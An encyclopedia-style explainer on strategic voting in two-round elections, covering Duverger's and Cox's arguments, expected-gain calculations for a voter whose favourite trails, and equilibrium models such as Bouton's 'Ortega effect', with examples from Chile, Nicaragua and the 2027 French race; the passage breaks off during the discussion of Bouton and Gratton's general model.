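# Strategic voting in the first round of two-round elections

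## How a two-round election works and what switching means

A two-round election fills a single office, such as a presidency. In the first round, each voter chooses one candidate. If no candidate gets more than half of the votes, the top two compete in a second round, called the runoff, and whoever gets more votes wins. A voter whose favourite seems likely to finish fourth may therefore do better to help another candidate reach the runoff. Political scientists and economists have argued since the 1950s about whether voters have good reason to do this and how many do.

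### The rule and its variants

Chile's 2025 presidential election followed the standard steps. In the first round, in November, Jeannette Jara came first with 26.8 per cent of the vote and José Antonio Kast second with 23.9 per cent, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation. Neither came close to an outright win, which means getting the share of votes required to win in the first round. Jara and Kast therefore became the runoff pair, the two candidates who reach the second round, and the country voted again on 14 December. Nearly half of the first-round vote had gone to eliminated candidates.

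*Electing Presidents in Presidential and Semi-Presidential Democracies* (Abebe and Bulmer, 2019), a guide for drafters of constitutions, gives the usual threshold for an outright win as 50 per cent plus one of the valid votes. Colombia also counts blank and spoiled ballots in the total, and Romania counts every registered voter, including those who don't vote, which makes an outright win much harder. Several Latin American countries set a lower threshold. In Costa Rica 40 per cent is enough. In Argentina a candidate needs 45 per cent, or 40 per cent and a lead of ten points over the runner-up. Ecuador and Bolivia require an absolute majority, or 40 per cent with the same ten-point lead.

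The number of candidates in the second round also varies. France elects its president by the top-two rule, but its legislative elections and many of its local ones can send three or more candidates to the second round, where the one with the most votes wins even without a majority. QoG's *Electoral System for the President*, an entry in a Swedish catalogue of political data, distinguishes this "majority-plurality" form from the "majority run-off" form, in which only two candidates advance. The difference matters for strategy because a candidate who finishes third is eliminated under the top-two rule but may advance in a French legislative district.

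The usual way to elect a president is now a top-two runoff, held when no candidate wins more than half the votes in the first round. Bormann and Golder, in *Democratic Electoral Systems Around the World, 1946-2020*, found that this method was used in 6 per cent of democratic presidential elections in the 1950s and 66 per cent in the 2010s. Much of that growth came as plurality became less common. Under plurality, there is one round and the candidate with the most votes wins, however small their share. Runoffs exist largely to prevent results like the 1992 election in the Philippines, where Fidel Ramos became president with less than 24 per cent of the vote.

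### Why supporters of the fourth candidate might leave

In an invented race, a right-wing front-runner R faces a centrist C, a moderate left candidate M and a left candidate L. The first column of figures shows the result if everyone votes for their favourite candidate, and the second shows the result if a quarter of L's supporters vote for M instead.

| Candidate | All vote for their favourite | A quarter of L's supporters vote for M |
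|---|---|---|
| R (right) | 34% | 34% |
| C (centre) | 24% | 24% |
| M (moderate left) | 23% | 26% |
| L (left) | 12% | 9% |
| Others | 7% | 7% |
| Runoff pair | R and C | R and M |

L trails C by twelve points in the table, so L's supporters cannot plausibly get L into the runoff, but they can easily decide whether C or M faces R there. C leads M by only one point, so M overtakes C if slightly more than one in twelve of L's supporters switch to M. Switching looks attractive to those who prefer M to C, provided M has a decent chance of beating R in the second round. But some of L's supporters may care little whether C or M faces R, and others may think that only C can beat R. How a voter should weigh these considerations is a question of expected gain.

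A viable candidate is one with a real chance of reaching the runoff, so R, C and M are viable here and L is not. A single ballot affects the outcome only in a pivotal event, when one more vote changes what happens next, such as a tie between C and M for second place. A tie for second that involves L is far less likely than one between C and M, and a ballot for L does nothing to break a tie between C and M.

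### Duverger's expectation and Cox's reply

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger thought that a second round removed the temptation to abandon a weak candidate in the first. Most discussions still start from two propositions he made in the 1950s. Duverger's law holds that plurality elections favour a two-party system, and Duverger's hypothesis holds that a simple majority with a second ballot "favors multipartyism". Part of the reasoning is that under plurality, a weak candidate's supporter has only one chance to influence the result and does better to vote for somebody who can win. With two ballots, the same voter can back the weak candidate first and a stronger one later. In Duverger's view, parties that have much in common also lose nothing by running separately, because "they can always regroup for the second ballot".

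In a popular account of two-round elections, people vote with the heart in the first round and with the head in the second. Official advice includes a similar idea. Abebe and Bulmer list as one of the system's advantages that people can vote for the candidate they really prefer in the first round, then against the one they like least in the runoff.

Strategic voting is needed more often under plurality than under a runoff, as Niou (2001) showed in general form. Under plurality, R would win the race in the table with 34 per cent, although C, M and L have 59 per cent between them. To stop R, some of their supporters would have to abandon their favourites. C, for instance, would need more than ten extra points from M's or L's supporters. Under a runoff, C's and M's supporters can vote for their favourites in the first round and wait for the second, and only L's have an obvious reason to reconsider.

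But "less often" is far from "never", and Duverger's argument has a gap, because voters can regroup for the second ballot only if a candidate worth supporting is still on it. If C and R go through, L's supporters can regroup behind C, the centrist, or not at all.

Most later work builds on the reply in *Strategic voting in single-member dual-ballot systems* (Cox 1997). Cox argued that strategic voting limits the number of viable candidates in the first round of a two-round election, much as it does under plurality, but that the limit is different. Political scientists call the underlying reasoning the "M+1" rule, where M is the number of places to fill (not the moderate left candidate above). With one place to fill, the serious contest is between the leading candidate and the closest challenger, so two candidates are viable and supporters of the third have a reason to switch. The first round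 of a runoff election has two places to fill, so three candidates can be viable and supporters of the fourth have a reason to switch.

On this account, Duverger's expectation is roughly right for a race with three serious candidates and wrong for one with four or more. Even with three, though, the possibility of an outright win in the first round can give voters a motive to desert their favorite candidate.

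Cox's result assumes that voters care only about the outcome of the current election and have rational expectations, meaning roughly that their beliefs about who is ahead are correct on average. Either assumption can fail. Some of L's supporters may want a respectable score for L to build on at the next election, and others may believe that L is about to surge. The count of three also depends on voters being able to tell who is fourth. If M and L were level at 17 or 18 per cent each, supporters of both would have a reason to combine but no obvious way to know which group should switch.

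The evidence on Duverger's hypothesis is mixed. Bormann and Golder report that in the 2000s and 2010s the median presidential election under plurality had close to two effective candidates (a count that gives small candidates little weight) and that elections under the absolute-majority rule had more, which fits the hypothesis. Cox, however, found no statistically significant effect of the runoff rule on the number of candidates in 16 democracies in the 1980s. Having more candidates also would not prove that people vote for their favorite, since politicians may enter a race for reasons of their own. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023) makes a more direct comparison, using surveys of about 74,000 people in 51 presidential elections. It found that voters deserted weak candidates no less often in first rounds than under plurality, and if anything slightly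 more often. Strategic voting is hard to measure with surveys, but this result counts against taking the heart-and-head slogan literally.

### Four reasons to vote strategically for someone else

The move from L to M is the simplest kind of strategic desertion, in which a voter leaves a weak candidate for a stronger, acceptable one. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections* (Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, 2021) calls it "weak-to-strong" voting. *Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022) translates the French name for it as "useful voting". This kind of switching also occurs under plurality, whereas the other kinds depend partly or wholly on a second round.

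A voter may also leave a strong candidate for one with better prospects in the runoff. Suppose polls show that R would beat M in the second round but lose to C. A supporter of M who strongly opposes R may then vote for C, even though M is viable. A candidate can do well against any single opponent but poorly in a crowded first round, so the top-two rule does not guarantee a place in the second round to a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat every other candidate one against one. *Majority runoff elections* (Bouton and Gratton, 2015) reports that in Peru's 2006 election, polls indicated that Lourdes Flores Nano would have beaten either of the other two serious contenders in a runoff, but she did not reach it.

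Voters may also switch to help a candidate win outright in the first round. If an acceptable front-runner has 48 per cent and a small ally has 5 per cent, the front-runner wins once three-fifths of the ally's supporters switch. Waiting for the runoff is risky because, as Bouton (2012) points out in *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections*, the two rounds never have quite the same electorate. Some people vote only in the first and some only in the second, so the candidate who seems stronger can still lose. Bouton's model makes the extreme assumption that the second round has an entirely new set of voters, but some doubt about the result is enough to give voters a reason to switch. Even without any doubt, they have a reason to switch if they would rather avoid the cost of a second election.

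A lower threshold for winning outright makes the first round riskier for a front-runner's opponents. In Nicaragua in 2006, a candidate could win outright with 40 per cent, or with 35 per cent and a lead of five points. Daniel Ortega won with 38 per cent, while two right-wing rivals took 28.3 and 27.1 per cent. Under the same rule R, at 34 per cent and ten points ahead of C, would need only about one more point to win outright. Supporters of C, M and L could no longer count on a second round in which to regroup.

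The last type is the pushover vote, in which a front-runner's supporter votes for a weak rival to give the front-runner an easy runoff. In the earlier polls where R would beat M but lose to C, if two points' worth of R's supporters vote for M, the first round ends with R on 32, M on 25 and C on 24, so R faces M in the runoff. This can work because, under runoff rules, an extra vote for a candidate can reduce that candidate's chance of winning. It also requires very good information, since too many R supporters voting for M could weaken R or carry M to victory. Bouton and Gratton knew of no study that had documented pushover voting in a runoff election, although commentators had alleged it in France in 2002.

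Plutowski and colleagues looked for several kinds of strategic voting in a national survey of Brazil's 2018 presidential election, in which thirteen candidates stood. They found that weak-to-strong voting was about as common as in other researchers' studies of single-round elections elsewhere, and they found little sign of the other kinds. This suggests that the move from L to M is the one that most needs explaining, although one survey in one country cannot settle the matter.

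### Misaligned is not the same as strategic

Researchers often define strategic voting as voting for someone other than one's first choice in order to influence the result. This definition combines a fact about the ballot with a fact about the voter's reasons, and either can be true without the other.

Whatever the voter's motive, a vote is sincere if it goes to the voter's favourite candidate and misaligned if it goes to anyone else. To classify a ballot, one needs to know only how the voter ranks the candidates and which one the voter chose. Researchers usually learn how voters rank the candidates from a stated ranking, which is the order of preference a voter gives an interviewer, either directly or through ratings that imply it.

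"Strategic" describes how a person decides. A strategic voter picks the ballot with the best expected result given what others are likely to do, and that ballot may well be sincere. A supporter of M who studies the polls, sees M one point behind C and votes for M is as strategic as anybody in the table, but comparing that voter's ranking with their ballot would not reveal it. A supporter of L who votes for a minor candidate to protest about fishing quotas casts a misaligned vote without any strategy. This is an expressive vote, meant to show support or send a message rather than change who wins. Expressive votes can also be sincere, as when someone votes for L knowing that L will finish fourth.

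Switching means voting in the first round for a candidate other than one's favourite in order to affect the result. It is narrower than a mismatch, which does not require that purpose. A vote counts as switching even if it is misguided. For example, a supporter of L who votes for M because of a misleading poll has switched, even if C was never within reach and the supporter gained nothing.

The official count records none of this, because ballots for M look the same whatever the voter's reason. M's 26 per cent in the table could include people who rank M first, supporters of L who want M in the runoff, supporters of R who hope for an easy opponent, and a few people who liked M's performance in the last television debate.

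## Deciding whether to leave a favourite who is likely to be eliminated

A supporter of L who is thinking of switching to M has to weigh how much better a runoff between M and R would be than one between C and R, and how likely a single ballot is to decide which one takes place. To combine these, the standard method has the voter score the candidates, put a value on each possible runoff, judge which tie for second place is most likely, and then calculate the average gain from each possible vote.

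*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009), which reports on experiments in France and Canada, describes the calculation in general terms. For each ballot they could cast, voters estimate every candidate's chance of winning the election, multiply it by the value they place on that victory, and add up the results. They then choose the ballot with the highest total.

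As before, R has 34 per cent, C 24, M 23 and L 12. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose R is sure to reach the runoff and cannot win outright.

### Scoring the candidates

The voter in this example gives L 100 points, M 80, C 45 and R 0. The two ends of the scale are arbitrary, since adding ten points to every score or doubling them all would not change any decision. The voter's decisions depend on where M and C fall between L and R. A score of 80 for M means that the voter would be equally happy with a certain win for M or a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of L winning and a 20 per cent chance of R winning. By the same test, the voter would slightly prefer a coin toss between L and R to a certain win for C.

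Voters have to come up with these numbers themselves, because polls cannot supply them and a ranking is not enough. Two people can both rank L first, M second, C third and R last and still need to vote differently, because one thinks M is nearly as good as L and the other thinks M is barely better than C. In their laboratory experiment, Blais and colleagues used payments to set the numbers for participants. They gave each participant a position on a scale from 0 to 20, placed five candidates on the same scale, and paid each participant 20 euros (or Canadian dollars) minus the distance between the participant and the winner. Someone at position 11 would earn 19 if the candidate at position 10 won, but only 10 if the candidate at position 1 did.

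### Valuing each runoff

A runoff is a gamble between two candidates, so its value lies somewhere between their scores. If U(i) is the voter's score for candidate i, the value of a runoff between i and j is

V(i, j) = Pr(i beats j) × U(i) + Pr(j beats i) × U(j)

Suppose L has a 0.40 chance of beating R in a runoff, M has a 0.45 chance and C has a 0.65 chance. Because R scores zero, the value of each runoff against R is the challenger's score multiplied by the challenger's chance of winning.

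| Challenger to R | Voter's score | Chance of beating R | Value of the runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |
| M | 80 | 0.45 | 36 |
| C | 45 | 0.65 | 29.25 |

The voter rates M 35 points above C but would gain only 6.75 points if M rather than C reached the runoff, because C is more likely to beat R. If L reached it instead of M, the voter would gain only another 4 points.

Four candidates can produce six possible runoffs, or three if we assume that R qualifies. If R might miss the runoff, the voter would also have to value L against M, L against C and M against C, which would be worth far more than the runoffs with R. An even contest between M and C, for example, is worth 62.5 points. A race with thirteen candidates, like Brazil's in 2018, has 78 possible runoffs, though only a few are likely.

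This step depends on each challenger's chance of beating R, and the closest evidence is a poll about a hypothetical runoff. Six months before France's 2027 presidential election, Lilley (2026) reported in *Latest polls suggest far-right vs far-left final round* that the far-right Marine Le Pen led the far-left Jean-Luc Mélenchon in such a poll. Pollsters have little reason to ask about a candidate in fourth place, so a supporter of L may have to guess how L would do against R.

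Even a good match-up poll gives a candidate's lead, not their chance of winning. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 polls of American general elections from 1998 to 2025 with the results. About 23 per cent of them missed the gap between the candidates by more than the theoretical margin of error, when only 5 per cent should have, and one in twenty missed it by about 13 points or more. If polling errors follow a bell curve of that width, C's 65 per cent chance of beating R corresponds to a poll lead of only about two and a half points, and M's 45 per cent chance corresponds to trailing R by a little under one point.

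C looks much stronger than M only because of a difference of less than three and a half points between two hypothetical match-ups, which is well within the range of ordinary polling error. If M's chance of beating R were below 0.37 instead of 0.45, the voter should prefer to see C in the runoff. On the same bell curve, M's poll would have to worsen by only about a point and a half for that to happen. The voter's preference is less sensitive to the estimate for C, whose chance would have to be above 0.80 before the runoff with C became the better one.

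Bouton and Gratton assume that every candidate has some chance of winning any runoff they reach, because campaigns continue after the first round and new information about the candidates can change voters' preferences.

### Judging which tie for second place is likeliest

One ballot can change the runoff pair here only by making or breaking a tie for second place, so the voter needs to know how likely each possible tie is relative to the others, but not its absolute probability. Suppose a tie between L and M is as likely as one between L and C, and a tie between M and C is 100 times as likely as either.

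Polls can show whether a ratio like that is reasonable, but the usual margin of error applies to one candidate's share, and the voter needs the margin for the gap between two. Pew Research Center gives the example of a subgroup of about 160 respondents, for which the margin is 8 points for a single candidate and 16 for the difference between two. Doubling the margin is about right when two candidates share nearly all the vote, but it overstates the uncertainty for smaller candidates. In Sense About Science USA's *Presidential Polling's Margin for Error*, two Republican contenders, Marco Rubio and Jeb Bush, have 8 and 4 per cent. The margin for the gap between them is 3 points, so sampling error would not readily explain Rubio's 4-point lead.

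For a poll of 1,000 people in the invented race, the same formula gives a margin of error of about 4.2 points for the gap between M and C and about 3.6 for the gap between L and C. M trails C by one point and could easily be ahead, but L trails by twelve, which is too much for sampling error to explain.

These margins cover only sampling error, and real polls are off by more. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, used more than 30,000 polls from 351 elections in 45 countries. In the last week of a campaign, the average of the polls missed a party's or candidate's share by 2.1 points. In the countries for which they had sample sizes, the typical miss was 1.8 points, whereas sampling error alone would have produced 0.7.

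Widening the two margins in the same proportion gives about 11 points for M and C and 9 for L and C, so L is still out of reach. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a tie between M and C is roughly twenty times as likely as one between L and C, and twelve times as likely as one between L and M. A tie between L and C also matters only if M has dropped below both of them. Ties that matter are therefore rarer still, which takes the ratio past 100. The guess of 100 to 1 is thus cautious for a poll from the final week.

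It would be rash to rule L out based on a poll from the previous autumn. Jennings and Wlezien found that polls taken 200 days before a presidential election missed each candidate's share by 5.9 points on average. With errors that large, L might turn out to be a contender, so a voter who can wait should decide close to the election.

In formal models the ratio is far higher. Bouton and Gratton assume that voters know the expected vote shares. The chance of any pivotal event then shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows, and it shrinks faster the further the expected result is from a tie. With only a thousand voters and the shares above, M and C would be hundreds of millions of times as likely to tie as L and C. A voter in such a model can consider only the most likely pivotal event, and turn to the next one only if two ballots are equally good in the first. Real voters do not know the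 shares that precisely, so ties involving L still matter a little to their choice.

### Comparing the ballots

The last step is to multiply the chance of each tie by what the voter would gain from breaking it. The gain from a ballot is the difference it makes compared with staying at home.

| Ballot | If M and C tie (100 units) | If L and M tie (1 unit) | If L and C tie (1 unit) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
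| M | 100 × (36 − 29.25) = 675 | 1 × (36 − 40) = −4 | 0 | 671 |
| L | 0 | 1 × (40 − 36) = 4 | 1 × (40 − 29.25) = 10.75 | 14.75 |
| C | 100 × (29.25 − 36) = −675 | 0 | 1 × (29.25 − 40) = −10.75 | −685.75 |

The voter should switch to M. A vote for L could still help, since L might just be in a tie for second, but it gains only about a forty-fifth as much as a vote for M. A vote for C is worse than not voting, because its main effect would be to push M out of the runoff.

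If a tie between M and C is k times as likely as each tie involving L, a vote for M gains 6.75k − 4 and a vote for L gains 14.75. Switching to M is therefore better when k is above about 2.8, so the guess of 100 for k could be too high by a factor of 35 without changing the decision. The decision is more sensitive to the estimated chances of beating R, because a modest error there can make C the better opponent. A voter with limited time would therefore learn more of use from the match-up polls than from a more precise estimate of L's chances.

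### When the best vote is for the third choice

Suppose the voter gives M 60 points instead of 80, with everything else unchanged. The ranking is still L, M, C, R, but the runoff between M and R is now worth 0.45 × 60 = 27 points, less than the 29.25 for the runoff between C and R. Repeating the sum with 100 units for the tie between M and C gives a gain of 214.25 for a vote for C, 23.75 for L and −238 for M. The voter's best ballot is therefore for C, their third choice, and a vote for M, their second choice, is the worst of the three.

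The two runoffs are equally good for a voter who gives M a score of 65, where M's chance of 0.45 times the score is 29.25. A voter who scores M higher should want M in the runoff, and one who scores M lower should want C there. Very close to 65, the difference is too small to justify voting for either of them. With the same chances for the ties, a voter who scores M between about 64.3 and 65.7 does best to vote for L.

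As a general rule, a voter who is choosing between M and C as R's opponent should skip M when

Pr(C beats R) × (U(C) − U(R)) > Pr(M beats R) × (U(M) − U(R))

For each challenger, the voter multiplies how much better than R that challenger would be by the challenger's chance of beating R, then backs the one with the higher result. Here C is about 1.44 times as likely as M to beat R, so M is worth supporting only if M's improvement over R is at least 1.44 times C's.

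Each candidate's score should be measured relative to R's. A voter who gives R 30 points instead of zero has less to fear from R, and so less reason to choose C for its better odds of beating R. For this voter, M is 50 points better than R, while C is only 15 points better. M's score would have to fall below about 52 before C became the better opponent for R. Voters who most want to stop R should therefore be the most willing to skip their second choice.

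Passing over M to vote for C also requires stronger evidence that L will be eliminated when M scores 60 instead of 80. With M at 60, the runoff with C is only 2.25 points better than the runoff with M, so a vote for C beats a vote for L only if a tie between M and C is at least about 15 times as likely as each tie involving L. With M at 80, a ratio of 2.8 was enough.

The same trade-off applies when the favourite is viable but has poor prospects in the runoff. In Bouton and Gratton's model, a front-runner faces two opponents. Supporters of the weaker opponent should vote for the stronger one if they only slightly prefer their favourite, but not if they strongly prefer their favourite. In the invented race, if L's chance of beating R fell below 0.36, the voter should want M in the runoff instead of L, however well L was polling, because a runoff with M would be worth more to the voter.

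In an example from Blais and colleagues, a participant sits at position 7 and the three viable candidates are at 6, 10 and 14. The participant would earn 19 euros if the candidate at 6 won, 17 for the centrist at 10 and 13 for the candidate at 14. The centrist would beat either of the others in a runoff, so any runoff that includes the centrist is worth 17 euros. A runoff between the candidates at 6 and 14 is a toss-up, worth (19 + 13) / 2 = 16 euros. The participant should therefore vote for the centrist, even though the favourite has a real chance of reaching the runoff, because a runoff with the centrist is worth one euro more. Working this out requires reasoning backwards from the second round, which many people may not do.

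### Pivotal events and the gain formula

The case with four candidates is easy when R is sure to reach the second round, because only ties for second place matter. Bouton and Gratton's model of a three-candidate runoff election also covers outright wins. They sort pivotal events into the three kinds at the top of the table below, where i, j and k are the candidates in any order. Bouton adds a fourth kind for elections that a candidate can win outright with less than half of the vote.

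| Pivotal event | Situation without the extra ballot | Effect of one more ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Second-rank, ki/kj | k leads without a majority; i and j are level for second | A vote for i puts i, not j, in the runoff with k |
| Threshold, i/ij | i is one vote short of a majority; j is second | A vote for i elects i at once and avoids a runoff with j |
| Threshold, ij/i | i has the barest majority; j is second | A vote for anyone but i forces a runoff between i and j |
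| Above-threshold, i/j (bar below half) | i and j are level and both past the bar | A vote for i elects i at once instead of j |

When winning outright takes a majority, the expected gain from voting for i, compared with abstaining, is the sum of eight terms:

G(i) = Pr(ki/kj) × (V(k, i) − V(k, j)) + Pr(ji/jk) × (V(j, i) − V(j, k))

\+ Pr(i/ij) × (U(i) − V(i, j)) + Pr(i/ik) × (U(i) − V(i, k))

\+ Pr(ki/k) × (V(k, i) − U(k)) + Pr(kj/k) × (V(k, j) − U(k))

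\+ Pr(ji/j) × (V(j, i) − U(j)) + Pr(jk/j) × (V(j, k) − U(j))

Each term is the chance of an event times the difference the ballot makes if the event happens. The first line covers ties for second place, and the second covers the chance of electing i outright. The remaining lines cover the chance of stopping k or j from winning outright. A fourth candidate adds more terms of the same kinds. If R is sure to qualify but cannot win outright, only the terms for second-place ties remain, and these give the sum already worked out for L, M and C.

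Blais and colleagues calculate differently from Bouton and Gratton but reach the same result. For each ballot a voter could cast, they multiply the chance of each runoff pair by each candidate's chance of winning that runoff, then add the results to get each candidate's overall chance of being elected. Bouton and Gratton count only the outcomes that the ballot would change. This is much less work for a voter, because a single ballot makes no difference in almost all the ways an election could go.

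Under the formula, L's supporter should make the same choice among L, M and C even if R comes close to half of the votes. Suppose there is a chance of 500 units that one ballot against R would force a runoff, M and C are equally likely to be R's opponent, and the chances of ties for second place are unchanged. Preventing R's victory gains 36 points if M is second and 29.25 if C is. This adds 250 × 36 + 250 × 29.25 = 16,312.5 to the gain from a vote for M. It adds the same amount to the gain from a vote for L or C, since a vote for any of the three is equally effective at keeping R from a majority.

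So a vote for M still gains 656.25 more than a vote for L, and the choice still depends on the race for second place. But even a vote for C is now far better than abstaining. The danger of an outright win by R is therefore a good reason to vote but not, by itself, a reason to leave L. Bouton and Gratton note an exception when R and the runner-up are both far ahead of everyone else. The next most likely pivotal event is then an outright win by the runner-up, and only a vote for the runner-up can help bring that about.

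L's supporter gains more by helping an acceptable front-runner win outright when the risk of an upset in the runoff is higher. Suppose that M, not R, leads with 49 per cent, that R is second and that M would win a runoff against R nine times out of ten. The runoff is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 points and an immediate victory for M is worth 80, so a vote that ends the election early gains 8 points. If M had a 99 per cent chance of winning the runoff, the gain would be only 0.8 points.

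Where the bar for a first-round win is below half, one vote can matter much more. With a bar at 40 per cent, R and M could tie at 41 per cent, and one more vote for M would elect M instead of R. The difference between them is 80 points, nearly twelve times the 6.75 points at stake in a tie between M and C for second place. The gain formula then needs two extra terms, Pr(i/j) × (U(i) − U(j)) and Pr(i/k) × (U(i) − U(k)), the same terms as in a plurality election.

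### When to stay with the favourite

Switching to M achieves nothing if M is already sure to reach the runoff. Blais and colleagues point out that such a vote is as pointless as one for a candidate who has no chance, since neither can affect who gets through. If M and R are both certain to reach the runoff, L's supporter loses nothing by voting for L. But if M is safe and R is competing with C for the other place, the best vote is for C, because it could replace a runoff between M and R, worth 36 points, with one between M and C, worth 62.5 if the two are evenly matched.

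A favourite who is close to second place is also worth voting for. If L had 21 per cent and the three possible ties were equally likely, a vote for L would gain 14.75, a vote for M would gain only 2.75, and a vote for C would lose 17.5. When the ties are equally likely, the best vote is for the candidate whose runoff against R the voter values most, which here is still L.

Whether unclear polls are a reason to stay with L depends on which candidates they fail to separate. If nobody can tell whether M or C is ahead, a tie between them is likely and the case for switching to M is strong. The case is weaker if nobody can tell which of L and M could catch C. Suppose C is clearly ahead of both, so a tie between L and M for second place is too unlikely to matter. A vote for L gains 10.75 points if L and C tie, and a vote for M gains 6.75 if M and C tie. The voter should then stay with L unless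 a tie between M and C is at least 1.6 times as likely as one between L and C.

French polls in the autumn of 2026 were close to this case. In mid-September, Mélenchon and Philippe, a former centre-right prime minister, were competing to face Le Pen in the runoff (Mollier-Sabet, 2026, *Sondage : Jean-Luc Mélenchon et Édouard Philippe se disputent le second tour*). A month later, several candidates were nearly tied for second place, and the centre-left's Raphaël Glucksmann was gaining ground (Topalidou, 2026, *New poll shows Le Pen’s lead widening in presidential vote*). By early November, an Ifop poll pointed to a runoff between Le Pen and Mélenchon (Carbonnet, 2026, *Sondage présidentielle 2027*).

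In Sondagio's *Sondage présidentielle 2027*, an average of eight pollsters' results up to 3 December, Le Pen had 33.6 per cent, Mélenchon 18.7, Philippe 12.1 and Glucksmann 11.8. Estimates for Le Pen alone ranged from 32 to 40 per cent. In September, a Glucksmann supporter who would rather see Philippe than Mélenchon in the runoff had a fairly clear reason to consider voting for Philippe. By December there was no longer such a reason in the polls. Philippe led Glucksmann by only 0.3 points, far too little to show which had the better chance of overtaking Mélenchon, and the first round was still more than four months away.

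Finally, some voters value the act of supporting L, which the gain formula leaves out. Blais and colleagues exclude expressive voting from their model by assumption. It can be added as a fixed bonus that the voter receives for choosing L whatever the result, but the bonus then tends to outweigh everything else. If the chance of a tie between M and C is one in 100,000, the advantage of voting for M rather than L is less than a ten-thousandth of a point on the voter's 100-point scale. Almost any satisfaction from voting for L would exceed that, which raises the question of why anyone acts on so small a chance. A voter who wants L to finish with a respectable score can count that too, though one ballot adds very little to the score.

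## What happens when many voters make the same calculation

A single voter can take the polls as given, because one ballot does not change them, but a group of supporters cannot. In the invented race, L's supporters are 12 per cent of voters and have good reason to switch to M, who trails C by one point. If all of them switched, M would have 35 per cent, eleven points more than C, and most of the switches would have been unnecessary. If they all foresaw this and went back to L, M would again trail C by one point.

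Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a set of votes that nobody wants to change given the result those votes lead everyone to expect. A race can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be bad for most voters. The concept doesn't explain how voters come to share an expectation, although polls are an obvious way.

### Two-candidate equilibria and the fear of an upset

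Bouton studied a majority that has to agree on a candidate. In terms of the invented race, without C, a united minority supports R, while the majority ranks R last but is divided between M and L. R should lose a runoff against either of them, because the whole majority would vote against R. R could still win, though, because Bouton draws a new set of voters for the second round.

According to Duverger, all three candidates should attract votes in the first round. Bouton proved that there is also an equilibrium in which the entire majority votes for M, and another in which it votes for L. Suppose everyone expects L to get no votes. A vote for L could then help only if L tied with R for second place while M fell short of half, which would require almost nobody to turn out. A vote for M helps if M is one vote short of half, because it elects M immediately and avoids a runoff that R might win.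 Both situations are very unlikely, but the first is far less likely. L's supporters therefore vote for M, and L gets no votes, as everyone expected.

This can happen even if L is the Condorcet winner. Bouton gives the example of an incumbent who is not the majority's best candidate. Each voter expects the others to stick with the incumbent, so each does too.

When a candidate needs half of the vote to win in the first round, Bouton's proof covers any race in which R has between 6.7 and 50 per cent support. If R has less than 6.7 per cent, the argument no longer works, because a near-tie in the first round followed by an upset in the second is less likely than an election in which almost nobody votes.

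The argument also fails if exactly the same people vote in both rounds. If M is one vote short of half in the first round, M is certain to beat R in the second. L's supporters gain nothing from ending the election early, so they return to L. Bouton showed that the two-candidate equilibria return if some new voters join for the second round. They also return if voters dislike the cost of a second election.

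The likelihood of an upset matters. If 10,000 people vote and the expected split is 56 to 44, R wins only if random differences in who turns up are about twelve times their usual size, so the risk is negligible. But Bouton also considers voters who learn from the situation in which their ballot counts. Their vote for M matters only if M and R are level in the first round. In that case, the new voters in the second round are probably evenly split too, and an upset is a serious possibility. For voters who reason this way, the equilibria exist however small R's expected support is.

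### When everyone can vote sincerely

In Bouton's model, everyone voting sincerely is an equilibrium in some races but not in others. Suppose R has 44 per cent, M 30 and L 26. A ballot is most likely to matter by deciding whether M or L faces R in the runoff. Either would almost certainly beat R, so M's and L's supporters can vote for their favourites.

Now suppose M has 38 per cent and L only 18. M is twelve points short of an outright win, while L is twenty points behind M. L's supporters do better to help M win outright, even after allowing for how unlikely R is to win a runoff. The two choices are very close, though, and helping M is clearly better only when there are tens of thousands of voters.

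Cox had a different reason to doubt that everyone would vote sincerely in a three-candidate race. He thought some of the front-runner's supporters would cast pushover votes. In Bouton's model, these supporters have little reason to do so, because M and L would do equally well against R in a runoff.

### A low bar and Nicaragua's 2006 election

If the threshold for winning in the first round is below half of the vote, sincere voting can elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to every other candidate head to head. Bouton calls this the Ortega effect, after Daniel Ortega, who won Nicaragua's 2006 presidential election.

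In Bouton's example, a candidate needs 40 per cent to win in the first round, and R has 41, M 30 and L 29. Everyone expects R to win outright, although 59 per cent of voters rank R last. L's supporters could stop R in two ways. They could lift M past R, but M is eleven points behind. Or they could push R's share below 40 per cent, only one point down, and force a runoff that R would almost certainly lose. A vote for L lowers R's share just as much as a vote for M, and it also helps L reach the runoff. So L's supporters vote for L, M's vote for M, and R wins.

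No single voter has made a mistake, and a slightly different poll would not change anyone's decision. A majority can also split its votes and let R win in a plurality election, but this is an equilibrium only if M and L have the same expected share. Otherwise, everyone who wants to stop R has a reason to vote for whichever of the two is ahead. On Bouton's account, a 40 per cent threshold, often defended as a compromise between plurality and a full majority requirement, can make a Condorcet loser more likely to win than under plurality, because the prospect of a runoff keeps the majority divided.

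In Nicaragua, polls had indicated that the split on the right would let Daniel Ortega, the left-wing candidate, win outright. Right-wing voters still divided almost evenly between Eduardo Montealegre and José Rizo. Bouton treats these voters as a majority that preferred either man to Ortega. Under earlier models, the only explanation for their behaviour was irrationality.

The case fits the theory but is not a strong test of it, because loyal partisans who ignored the polls would have split in the same way. Nicaragua's rule also gave right-wing voters a reason to unite that is missing from the simple example. With only 38 per cent, Ortega needed a five-point lead to win outright. If just under five per cent of voters had switched from Rizo to Montealegre, Ortega's lead would have fallen below five points, forcing a runoff. Bouton states that the Ortega effect survives a lead requirement as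 long as the front-runner's expected lead exceeds it, as Ortega's did. But such a rule makes a vote for the runner-up more useful than a vote for the third-placed candidate.

### Bouton and Gratton's general model

Bouton and Gratton dropped the assumption of a divided majority and a united minority. Their three-candidate model includes voters with every possible ranking and every strength of preference. The threshold for winning in the first round is half of the vote, and each candidate has a fixed chance of winning each possible runoff. They call the candidate with the most expected votes R. Of the other two, S (for strong) is more likely than W (for weak) to beat R in a runoff, though W can still be ahead of S in the first round.

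Some game theorists consider only "strictly perfect" equilibria, which survive any sufficiently small change in the expected vote shares, such as a small error in a poll. This test excludes patterns of voting that depend on everyone knowing the result to several decimal places.

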